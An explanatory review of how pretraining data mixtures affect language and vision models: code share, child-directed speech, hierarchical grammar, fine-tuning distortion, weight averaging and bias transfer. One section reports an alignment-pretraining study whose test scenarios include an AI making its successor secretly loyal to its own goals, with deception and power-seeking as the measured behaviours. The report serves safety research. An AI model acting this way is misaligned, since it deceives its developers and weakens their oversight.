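Natural text makes up nearly all of a typical language model's pretraining data, and developers decide how much of it to take from web pages, books, code and other sources. The proportions vary between models. Code made up 4.5% of the data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025).

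Even researchers who vary only the mixture often report just ordinary benchmark accuracy. A few use controlled tests, with sentences for which two rules give different answers or new combinations of familiar words. None of the experiments below measured performance under a natural distribution shift.

### Adding code or replacing text with it

A developer with a fixed training budget can add code only by removing text. If the model then gets worse at English, the cause could be the code or the missing text. The developer could instead keep all the text and train longer on added code, but then any improvement could come from the longer training.

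Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used both designs. They pretrained models with 374 million parameters on web text and public code, with five random seeds for each mixture. When code replaced text, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, of which up to 90% were code. When they added code, every model received 132 billion tokens of text, and code made up a share m of the total, so

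N_total = 132 billion / (1 − m)

A model with 25% code therefore trained on 176 billion tokens, and one with 50% code on 264 billion. Petty and colleagues also trained models on text alone, using the same token totals, so they could compare a model that had 50% code to one trained on the same amount of text and to one trained on the same total number of tokens.

They fine-tuned the models to translate sentences into logical formulas. For example, "a hedgehog ate the cake" becomes something like eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake). The test sentences combined familiar parts in new ways. In the easier cases, a word such as "hedgehog" was the subject of a sentence after being only an object in fine-tuning. In the harder ones, a phrase such as "on the mat" described the subject after describing only objects in fine-tuning. Like the earlier tests with shapes and colours, this is a controlled test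 of composition, although the pretraining text may well have used "hedgehog" as a subject.

With simplified formulas, code improved accuracy on the harder cases both when it replaced text and when it was added to it. A fitted line rose by 14.7 points between 0% and 100% code when code replaced text, and by 16.5 points when it was added, which implies a gain of 7 or 8 points from no code to half code. Models with added code also beat text-only models trained for just as long, so longer training does not explain the gain. With the original, more complicated formulas, accuracy on the harder cases stayed near zero.

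Code and the formulas are both full of brackets, so Petty and colleagues checked whether code had simply taught the models to write well-formed output. They found that code made little difference to how often the brackets in the models' answers balanced. They conclude that code helped the models assign words to the right roles. The check is crude, since a formula can be malformed even if its brackets balance, but it rules out the simplest explanation.

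The benefit did not extend to a similar test in plain English, where the models had to turn active sentences into passive ones, again with new combinations of familiar parts. Accuracy fell as the share of code rose, even when the amount of text stayed the same, so a shortage of English cannot be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suggest that the proportion of natural language matters as well as the amount.

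They also measured the models' ordinary benchmark accuracy, without fine-tuning, on BigBench, a large collection of varied tasks. Code improved multi-digit arithmetic, but when it replaced text, the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code. Code reduced accuracy on general knowledge, finding the part that several words share, and working out what an indirect answer implies.

To see whether code helped overall, Petty and colleagues fitted a line to each task's scores and compared the slopes with those from randomly shuffled data. On the multiple-choice tasks, when code replaced text, the slopes varied significantly more than expected by chance, and their upper quartile was significantly higher, but their average was not. They conclude that code tends to improve performance in aggregate, but these results fit better with the replacement making a model better at some tasks and worse at others.

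### How much code, and when

Aryabumi and colleagues worked with models of 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, replacing more of the text with code in each successive model. The table shows the change in average score, as a percentage of the text-only model's score, on 11 reasoning benchmarks and two sets of factual questions.

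| Share of code | Reasoning | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Still about level | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

These are relative changes, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50 to only 51.7. All the benchmarks measure ordinary accuracy. The loss of knowledge is unsurprising, since a model cannot learn facts from text the developer has removed.

Aryabumi and colleagues then varied the order of the data. One model trained on code for 200 billion tokens and then on a mixture of 90% text and 10% code for another 200 billion. A second trained on equal parts of code and text throughout. Code made up 55% of the first model's training data and 50% of the second's, but the first scored 8.8% higher than a text-only model on reasoning and the second only 3.2% higher. Order therefore seems to matter, although starting a second phase of training may help by itself.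 Training a text-only model in two phases would have tested this.

The best model for factual knowledge began training on equal parts code and text, then moved to mostly text. It scored 4.1% higher than the text-only model. Aryabumi and colleagues say it beat the model that began with code alone by 21%, but their other figures imply a gap of only about 4%, so it is unclear how much worse starting with code alone is. The main trends were the same at 2.8 billion parameters.

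Code also helped at the end of pretraining. Developers often finish pretraining with a short phase on high-quality data while lowering the learning rate. When 20% of the data in this phase was code, reasoning improved by 3.6% and factual knowledge by 10.1%. Without code, reasoning did not improve and knowledge rose by 3.1%. It is therefore hard to claim that code generally reduces a model's knowledge.

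The kind of code mattered too. Among models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the data with verified Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9%. The problems came from a private dataset, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the experiment.

### Keeping track of objects

Programmers constantly change the values of variables, so training on code might teach a model to track things that change. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested this with descriptions of seven boxes. A description might begin with a car in Box 0, remove the car, and put a plane in its place. The model has to state what each box contains. Kim and colleagues controlled the number of changes and scored untouched boxes separately, because a model can get those right by copying.

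One study compared released models with versions trained further on code. Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on about 500 billion more tokens, did clearly better than Llama 2 on boxes whose contents had changed, at both 13 and 70 billion parameters. A DeepSeek model also improved after training on 2 trillion more tokens. The gains were small for Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters and Gemma at 8 billion, and neither version of these two models beat a random baseline on boxes whose contents had changed several times.

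The test is controlled, but the code models had trained for longer, which confounds the comparison of training data. Kim and colleagues also tested models with further training on mathematics and found no consistent benefit, but some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller. To isolate the effect of code, they would have needed another version of each model with the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

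Code is also only one part of a mixture. Of the mixtures that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, Marin is 6.1% code and OLMo3 is 7.1%. Yet at 3 billion parameters, training first on brackets raised average benchmark accuracy for models that then trained on Marin, but not for those that then trained on OLMo3. The small difference in code is unlikely to explain this. OLMo3 has less web text and more scanned academic papers than Marin, and the two also differ in their sources and filtering. The comparison does not show which of these differences matters.

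### Simpler text and hierarchical grammar

English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead will write "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The correct rule is hierarchical, because it depends on how the clauses fit together, while the incorrect one is linear and depends only on word order. Both rules give the right question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", so sentences like it can serve as the ambiguous training set in the preference test described earlier.

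Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, used this test to compare kinds of pretraining text. They pretrained small encoder-decoder transformers, which read an input and then write an output, and fine-tuned each five times. In all eight network designs, models pretrained on 5 million words of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed speech to children, moved the right verb more often than models pretrained on 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives results for the design that did best after pretraining on CHILDES.

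| Pretraining text | Words | Right verb moved |
|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 5 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and CHILDES | 105 million | 20% |
| C4 web text | 100 million | 67% |
| C4 and CHILDES | 105 million | 60% |

Models trained on Simple Wikipedia, which has a smaller vocabulary and shorter sentences than ordinary Wikipedia, also needed less text. They scored above 50% with 100 million words, while models trained on ordinary Wikipedia needed a billion. On a second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, the datasets ranked in a similar order, but most scores were close to 100%.

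The size of CHILDES's advantage is uncertain. Mueller and Linzen stopped pretraining after 130,000 steps because that gave CHILDES its best results on these grammar tests, and they used the same number of steps for Wikipedia. They also pretrained each design on each source only once. The model with ten times as much Wikipedia text did worse than the one with less, which suggests that chance in pretraining may have a large effect on these results.

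Adding CHILDES to the larger collections did not help, but this is a weak test of mixing because CHILDES made up less than 5% of the words in the combined text. Mueller and Linzen suggest training on speech to children first and other text afterwards, much as others have done with artificial languages, but they did not try it.

*Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), however, later reported that models trained on CHILDES mostly had worse syntactic ability than models trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because Warstadt and colleagues found that a model can recognise correct grammar and still prefer a surface rule.

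The advantage may also depend little on whether the speech is addressed to children. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) removed syntactic information from the training text and tested how well models learned verb meanings. The removal impaired learning with every source, but less with speech, whether to children or adults, than with writing. Simpler spoken language in general may therefore offer some of the same benefits, at least for verbs.

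### Why some training runs choose the wrong rule

Mueller and Linzen could not tell which property of simple text helped, because speech to children has both a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) separated some of these properties by generating the text themselves. They trained small transformers from random weights on sentences built from a vocabulary of 72 tokens, with 50 random seeds for each dataset.

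The important property was centre embedding, where one clause interrupts another, as "who doesn't sing" does in the sentence about the unicorn. A model can't reliably find a verb's subject in such sentences by looking at nearby words. That usually works when the extra clause comes at the end of the sentence, as in "the dogs that do wait", because it doesn't interrupt another clause.

Qin and colleagues could not put centre-embedded sentences into the question task without giving away the answer, so they added a second task, copying sentences unchanged, and varied the sentences in that task. When none of the copied sentences had centre embedding, all 50 models failed to learn the hierarchical rule for questions. When every copied sentence had it, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. All the models scored 100% on ordinary test questions.

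Mixed data made the result unpredictable. With 10% of the copied sentences lacking centre embedding, some runs settled on the hierarchical rule, others settled on the linear one, and still others kept switching. Qin and colleagues measured the switching by the average change in accuracy between checkpoints on the sentences where the rules disagree:

TV = average of |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

If accuracy went from 20% to 80%, then to 30%, then to 90%, the changes would be 60, 50 and 60 points, so TV would be about 57. A run that had settled on either rule would have a TV near zero.

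Every stable run on these mixtures ended near 0% or 100%, so an average of 50% over seeds may describe none of the stable models. This suggests one possible reason for the wide variation that McCoy and colleagues found between fine-tuning runs. The data may support two rules, and which one a model learns may depend on chance.

A greater variety of sentence structures also helped the models commit to a rule, though not always the hierarchical one. When the copied sentences had fewer than five different structures, the models memorised them instead of learning a general rule. With about 5 to 20 structures, the models were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. But when nearly all the sentences lacked centre embedding, greater variety among the few that had it made the models settle on the linear rule.

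Qin and colleagues found that complex sentences help, while Mueller and Linzen found that simple text helps. These findings may be compatible, because Qin and colleagues' complex sentences used a tiny vocabulary. A good mixture might therefore combine common words with varied and fairly complex structures. However, neither experiment varied vocabulary and sentence structure independently, and Qin and colleagues warn that results from their artificial sentences may not carry over to larger models.

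### Text about AI and the behaviour of AI assistants

A pretraining mixture can also affect how a model behaves as an assistant. Developers mostly set this behaviour in post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. But pretraining text contains many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off, and a model might learn from these how an AI is expected to act.

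Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. The first received ordinary data. For the second, a filter removed most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, and repeats of other documents replaced what was removed. The other two received ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

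The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues based 2,671 of the questions on articles and similar sources, and generated synthetic documents about the situations in them. They based the other 1,503 on textbooks and generated no documents about those situations. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

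| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the last two rows is the most informative, because both models received the same amount of extra text about AI, but the AI behaved differently in each set of texts. The effect of filtering is harder to interpret. Tice and colleagues note that the filtered model probably knew little about high-stakes situations, so it may have chosen differently because it did not recognise what the harmful action would achieve.

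All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then training on pairs of answers to favour the better one. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

The effect of the documents about badly behaved AI did not last in the same way. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. Documents added later in pretraining did produce a lasting increase in harmful choices, so the order of the data matters here too.

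Adding documents about good behaviour late in pretraining was also enough to get most of the benefit. After post-training, the model made harmful choices 13.2% of the time when the documents were added throughout pretraining, and 15.2% when they were added only in the last 1%, which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Before post-training, adding them late had the larger effect. A developer could therefore try this on an existing model. The result also gives little support to the idea that early pretraining has an especially lasting effect.

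The average score on seven ability benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but when documents were added throughout training, accuracy fell by 11 points on both school science questions and a test of physical common sense.

### Objections to the alignment experiment

The documents covered the same situations as the article questions, so they may have taught the models the answers. Harmful choices also fell on the textbook questions, from 40% to 6%, which partly answers this objection. But the same language model wrote the textbook questions, in the same two-choice format, so the models may have learned to recognise the answer that sounds like good AI behaviour without becoming more likely to act that way.

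Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions measure a model's tendency to choose an answer, not its ability or willingness to act on it. A more realistic test would give the model tools and a long task, but their models were too weak for that. They carefully changed the pretraining data but measured the result with benchmark questions. The textbook questions test a modest change of topic, not a natural shift in the conditions of use.

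Each version was also pretrained only once, which took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The error bars cover changes in prompt wording, not random seeds. Tice and colleagues cite work that found that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. The drop from 45% to 9% is unlikely to be chance, especially since late additions also worked. The rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain, and it did not appear on the textbook questions.

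Whether the effect survives post-training depends on what post-training contains. In this study, the safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI. Post-training aimed at these behaviours, or the reinforcement learning that leading laboratories now use, might have removed much of the difference. However, Tice and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining, and that larger models do so more.

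Tice and colleagues also describe two earlier ways to intervene in pretraining. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining itself. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed that thorough filtering can keep a model from learning chosen technical topics. Filtering limits what a model knows, whereas the added documents are meant to change how it uses that knowledge. Tice and colleagues think developers may need both, for instance using filtering to keep out detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning.

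The added documents did not protect against every kind of later training. Other researchers have found that fine-tuning a well-behaved model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent this.

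## What survives fine-tuning and what pretraining cannot repair

Fine-tuning can reduce the robustness that a model gains from well-chosen pretraining data. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five test sets with natural distribution shifts fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

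### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues trace much of this kind of loss to the output layer (*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, 2022). A pretrained network usually gets a new output layer for the downstream task, whose weights start random or at zero. Fine-tuning then changes the features while the output layer is still wrong.

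The mechanism appears even in a network with two inputs and one feature. The feature is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the output layer multiplies it by v. Suppose the correct answer is always 3x₁ + 4x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, with b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.8, so the correct v is 5. The downstream training data contain only the input (1, 0), whose answer is 3.

A linear probe keeps the feature and solves 0.6v = 3. It finds v = 5, which is right for every input. Fine-tuning starts from v = 0 and changes all the weights. If e = 3 − v·b₁ is the current error and η the learning rate, one step changes

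v by 2ηe·b₁, b₁ by 2ηe·v, and b₂ by 0

The weight b₂ never changes because x₂ is zero in training. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 0.36, and training stops when v·b₁ = 3. This gives b₁ ≈ 1.78 and v ≈ 1.68.

| | Answer for (1, 0) | Answer for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 4 |
| Linear probe | 3 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 3 | 4 |

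Fine-tuning enlarged the feature along the first axis, so v did not have to grow to 5. The feature along the second axis did not change, so the small v makes the answer there too small. Stopping early would not help, because the answer for (0, 1) climbs from 0 to 1.34 and never gets closer to 4 than that.

The remedy is to train the output layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the first stage ends at v = 5 with no error, so the second stage changes nothing. Real features are imperfect, so the second stage can still improve them, but it no longer has to compensate for a bad output layer.

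Plain fine-tuning would do better in this example if the correct answer were 3x₁ + x₂. The pretrained feature would then be a poor guide to the second axis, and fine-tuning's 1.34 would be closer to the correct value than the linear probe's 4.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the distortion also occurs in larger two-layer linear networks, then compare the three methods on real networks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

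| Test | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 6 ordinary test sets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average of 10 shifted test sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, from North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

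Plain fine-tuning beat the linear probe on CIFAR-10.1, where the shift is tiny. It also won by 71% to 66% on a shifted test of animal photographs when the researchers started from a checkpoint with worse features. Both results agree with the theory, as does a check on early stopping. Even when the researchers used the shifted test images to decide when to stop, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, below the linear probe's 67.1%.

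The theory fits the networks' internal changes less closely. It implies that features for inputs unlike the training data hardly change, but in one ResNet-50, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images by an average distance of 0.0167, nearly as far as those of ordinary images (0.0188). Training the output layer first cut both distances to about a twentieth, so this remedy preserves the features even though the exact cause of the damage is uncertain.

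A bad initial output layer cannot be the only reason fine-tuning reduces robustness. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning with CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which was already a good output layer, and their model still lost nearly 5 points of accuracy under distribution shift.

### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues recover the lost robustness after fine-tuning instead of trying to prevent the loss. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new model's weights are

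θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either original. The table shows accuracy in percent for the CLIP model from the start of this section.

| Test | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
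| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |

The averaged model beat both originals on every test. On six other shifts, it beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points, including 3.5 on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife cameras. It never lost more than 0.3 points on the corresponding ordinary test.

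In the simplest case, fine-tuning changes only the output layer, so averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models also averages their scores. Suppose the zero-shot model scores a sketch 6 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", while the fine-tuned model gives it 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the averaged model chooses "dog", as the more confident zero-shot model did. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tended to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones.

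This argument no longer applies when every layer has changed. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights normally gives a network no better than chance. Fine-tuned weights seem to stay close enough to the starting weights that accuracy remains high all along the line between them, but nobody had a full explanation when the method appeared.

Averaging also makes the training settings matter less. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by up to 8 points, a gap that a developer who checks only ordinary validation accuracy would miss.

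### Later versions of these methods

Averaging needs a pretrained model that can already do the task, and most networks without a text encoder cannot. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) avoids this problem by averaging a linear-probe model with a model fully fine-tuned from that linear probe. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) uses an averaged model as a teacher for an ordinary fine-tuned one. This helped considerably, but the paper's own method, fine-tuning on masked images, did better, especially under distribution shift.

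*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight averaging to mathematical problems. A language model gives more varied answers early in fine-tuning and is more often right at the first attempt later on. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint aims to keep both qualities. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model reached higher first-attempt accuracy, with less data, than training that started from either checkpoint alone. The method was designed for CLIP models but also helps language models, although this use concerns variety more than robustness to a specified distribution shift.

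### Biases in the downstream data

Preserving pretrained features helps only if they include what the model needs to handle the distribution shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) compared 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some pretrained models had high effective robustness on sketches, but none exceeded 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion captioned images.

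Their explanation starts from logistic regression. If gradient descent begins at weights w₀ and reaches the lowest possible training loss, the final weights are

ŵ = w* + P w₀

w* depends only on the downstream training data. P w₀ is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions along which those data never vary. Pretraining can affect the result only through P w₀.

The red squares and blue circles from the first section show both cases. Let shape be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and colour +1 for red and −1 for blue. The model computes w₁·shape + w₂·colour and answers A if the total is positive. Suppose also that 10% of the training labels are wrong. (With perfect labels, ever larger weights would keep lowering the loss, and the theorem would not apply.)

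If all the training images are red squares or blue circles, the loss depends only on w₁ + w₂ and is lowest when that sum is ln 9, or about 2.20. Every training step changes both weights equally. A model that starts at (2, 0), using only shape, ends at about (2.10, 0.10). One that starts at (0, 2), using only color, ends at about (0.10, 2.10). Both fit the training data equally well, but they label a red circle differently because pretraining gave them different starting weights.

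If the training data also includes some red circles and blue squares, only one pair of weights minimises the loss, and both models converge to it. If red objects are more often labelled A than blue objects of the same shape, both models will rely partly on colour, and their performance will drop equally when that relation is reversed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a shift in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and out-of-support otherwise. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining can help with out-of-support shifts, which require extrapolation, but not with failures caused by biases in the downstream data.

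### Testing the rule

They first built four shifts from ImageNet. Two were in-support: a colour tint that predicted the label in training but not in the test, and a change in how often each class appeared. The other two were out-of-support: random tints absent from training, and upside-down images. They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers in three ways, one of which trained the output layer first. Effective robustness was substantial on the two out-of-support shifts and close to zero on the two in-support ones. It stayed close to zero on the in-support shifts when they made the biases stronger or weaker.

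Natural shifts usually combine more than one kind of change, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones. They used it to divide each shifted test set into images that looked as if they could have come from ImageNet and images that did not. On sketches and ImageNet-R, pretrained models had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar images than on the familiar ones. But pretraining does not always help with unfamiliar images. On ImageNetV2, pretrained models had very little effective robustness on either group, perhaps because its images are harder.

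If pretraining and bias correction repair different faults, using both should work better than using either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images by combining a pretrained CLIP network with a method that retrains the last layer on data balanced across groups. The test images were several years newer than the training images, and some regions had few examples. Each method alone improved accuracy in the worst region, and the combination improved it most. The two methods also corrected errors on largely different images, which is better evidence that they repair different faults than the accuracy gain is.

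### Sixty-four images against a whole dataset

The rule suggests that fine-tuning data does not need to be varied if pretraining can supply the variety. Above all, the fine-tuning data should be free of misleading correlations, which are much easier to remove from a small dataset than from a large one.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, by training networks to tell blond hair from other colours. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. The researchers used only photographs of women and edited a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour. Age, hairstyle and everything else stayed the same, so only hair colour could predict the label. Each pair of images is an intervention on a single factor, as defined in the first section.

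A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than networks trained from scratch. The same model had high accuracy and high effective robustness when fine-tuned on just 64 images from the edited set, none of which showed a man. Effective robustness was measured by accuracy on the worst of four groups (blond and non-blond men and women). Networks trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more examples.

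Balancing the four groups worked less well than editing. But editing depends on knowing which property to change and having a tool that changes nothing else. Hair colour is an easy case, but it would be much harder to edit a chest scan so that only the disease differed.

### Exceptions to the rule

The clearest evidence that pretraining can help even when downstream data are biased comes from language models. Lifu Tu and colleagues (2020), as discussed by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, argue that pretrained language models sometimes cope better with spurious features because they generalise better from a few counterexamples in the training data. Similarly, in Warstadt and colleagues' inoculation experiments, models pretrained on more text needed a smaller share of unambiguous sentences to switch to the grammatical rule.

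Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that learning from a few counterexamples is a kind of extrapolation. That is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to refute, because almost any benefit on biased data could count as extrapolation. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the minimum of a simple loss. A deep network can memorise a few counterexamples without changing its predictions on other examples, so its initial weights may still matter when counterexamples are rare. The rule is most reliable when the downstream data contain many examples of every combination but still favour the wrong feature.

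### Biases that come from pretraining

The term P w₀ also has a drawback, because fine-tuning doesn't change pretrained behaviors that the downstream data never involve. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and pretrained a ResNet-18 on the modified dataset. They then adapted the network to several downstream datasets that contained no yellow squares, and measured how often adding a square made it misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

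The square caused more errors in networks pretrained on images that included it than in networks pretrained on clean images. The effect was strongest with frozen features and weaker, but still present, after full fine-tuning. It appeared even when few pretraining images had the square, and making the square more common did not consistently strengthen the effect.

More natural biases persisted too. In one experiment, the pretraining photographs showed people with dogs but never with cats. After fine-tuning on pictures of cats and dogs without people, the network's predictions still depended heavily on whether a person was present. Even standard ImageNet pretraining produced lasting biases. ImageNet has classes for chain-link fences and tennis balls, and laying a chain-link pattern or a yellow disc over CIFAR-10 images skewed the predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet but not of networks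 trained only on CIFAR-10.

Training on clean downstream data therefore does not guarantee an unbiased model. Adding the yellow square to downstream training images at random, regardless of class, worked when every layer was fine-tuned, but it did not fully remove the bias when the features were frozen. A linear probe trained on a face dataset with equal numbers of young and old men and women also kept an association between men and old age from pretraining.

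Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They also found that fine-tuned models inherit biases, but that relatively minor changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with almost no loss of performance. The two studies agree on the main point, that the downstream data must include the misleading feature and break its link with the label. This requires knowing about the bias first, and nobody would think to check for one as arbitrary as a yellow square.

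Freezing the features thus preserves whatever pretraining taught, good or bad. It protected the networks in Kumar and colleagues' tests from distortion, but it also kept the networks in Salman and colleagues' tests from unlearning their response to the square.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Language models usually go through several rounds of training after pretraining, and each can damage what the model learned before. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on instruction following and about 2% on question answering. It performed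 at the level of a version pretrained on half as much text.

These checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was still changing, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in models that had trained longer.

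Suppose perplexity before fine-tuning is 30, 25 and 23 at three stages of pretraining, and fine-tuning adds 2, 4 and 8. Perplexity after fine-tuning is then 32, 29 and 31, so the middle model ends up best. Fine-tuning with a larger learning rate increases perplexity more, and further pretraining starts to make the fine-tuned model worse at an earlier stage. A smaller learning rate delays that point, but the model may then learn less from the new data.

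The effect did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, possibly because they had not trained for long enough. OLMo-1B passed its turning point at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for the larger models. If this ratio determines the turning point, the larger models would reach it at around 17 trillion tokens. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so models of similar size already train on nearly that much data. The study's benchmarks measure how much general ability a model keeps, but provide little evidence about its robustness to a particular shift.

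### Showing the model the data early

A developer who releases a model cannot control how others will fine-tune it. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, asked in May 2026 whether the developer can make a skill more durable beforehand. Their experiments have three stages:

1. Pretrain a model on web text, with or without some of the data for the target skill mixed in.
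2. Train it on the target data, such as text about music.
3. Fine-tune it on something else, such as chemistry, and measure how much its loss on the target data has risen.

The main experiments used models with 135 million parameters, pretrained on about 10 billion tokens of web text. The music dataset had at most 300 million tokens. When the second stage continued until the model stopped improving, seeing music during pretraining made almost no difference to the final loss on music. But after the chemistry stage, the models that had seen music during pretraining had forgotten less of it. Two models can therefore perform equally well on release but forget different amounts during further training.

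The early models had seen more music in total, so Feng and colleagues repeated the test with exactly one pass through the music data, divided between the first two stages. Moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at music on release but better after the chemistry stage. They conclude that splitting the data works better than putting it all in either stage. But they also report that retention improved consistently as the pretraining share rose, so it is unclear how much music data a developer should save for the second stage.

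The explanation uses a two-layer linear network, which learns strong features first and may never learn weak ones. If target data makes up a share α of the pretraining mixture, a feature of strength β has an effective strength of αβ. If the network learns only features with an effective strength above 0.05, it learns a feature with β = 10 when target data makes up just over 0.5% of the mixture. Once the network has a separate feature for music, fine-tuning on chemistry does not change it. Without that feature, fine-tuning on music in the second stage has to alter features that chemistry also uses, and fine-tuning on chemistry in the third stage overwrites them.

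Mixing 1% of ordinary web text into the second stage added to the benefit of early exposure, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The main result held for models with a billion parameters, although the extra web text did less to preserve the target skill at that size.

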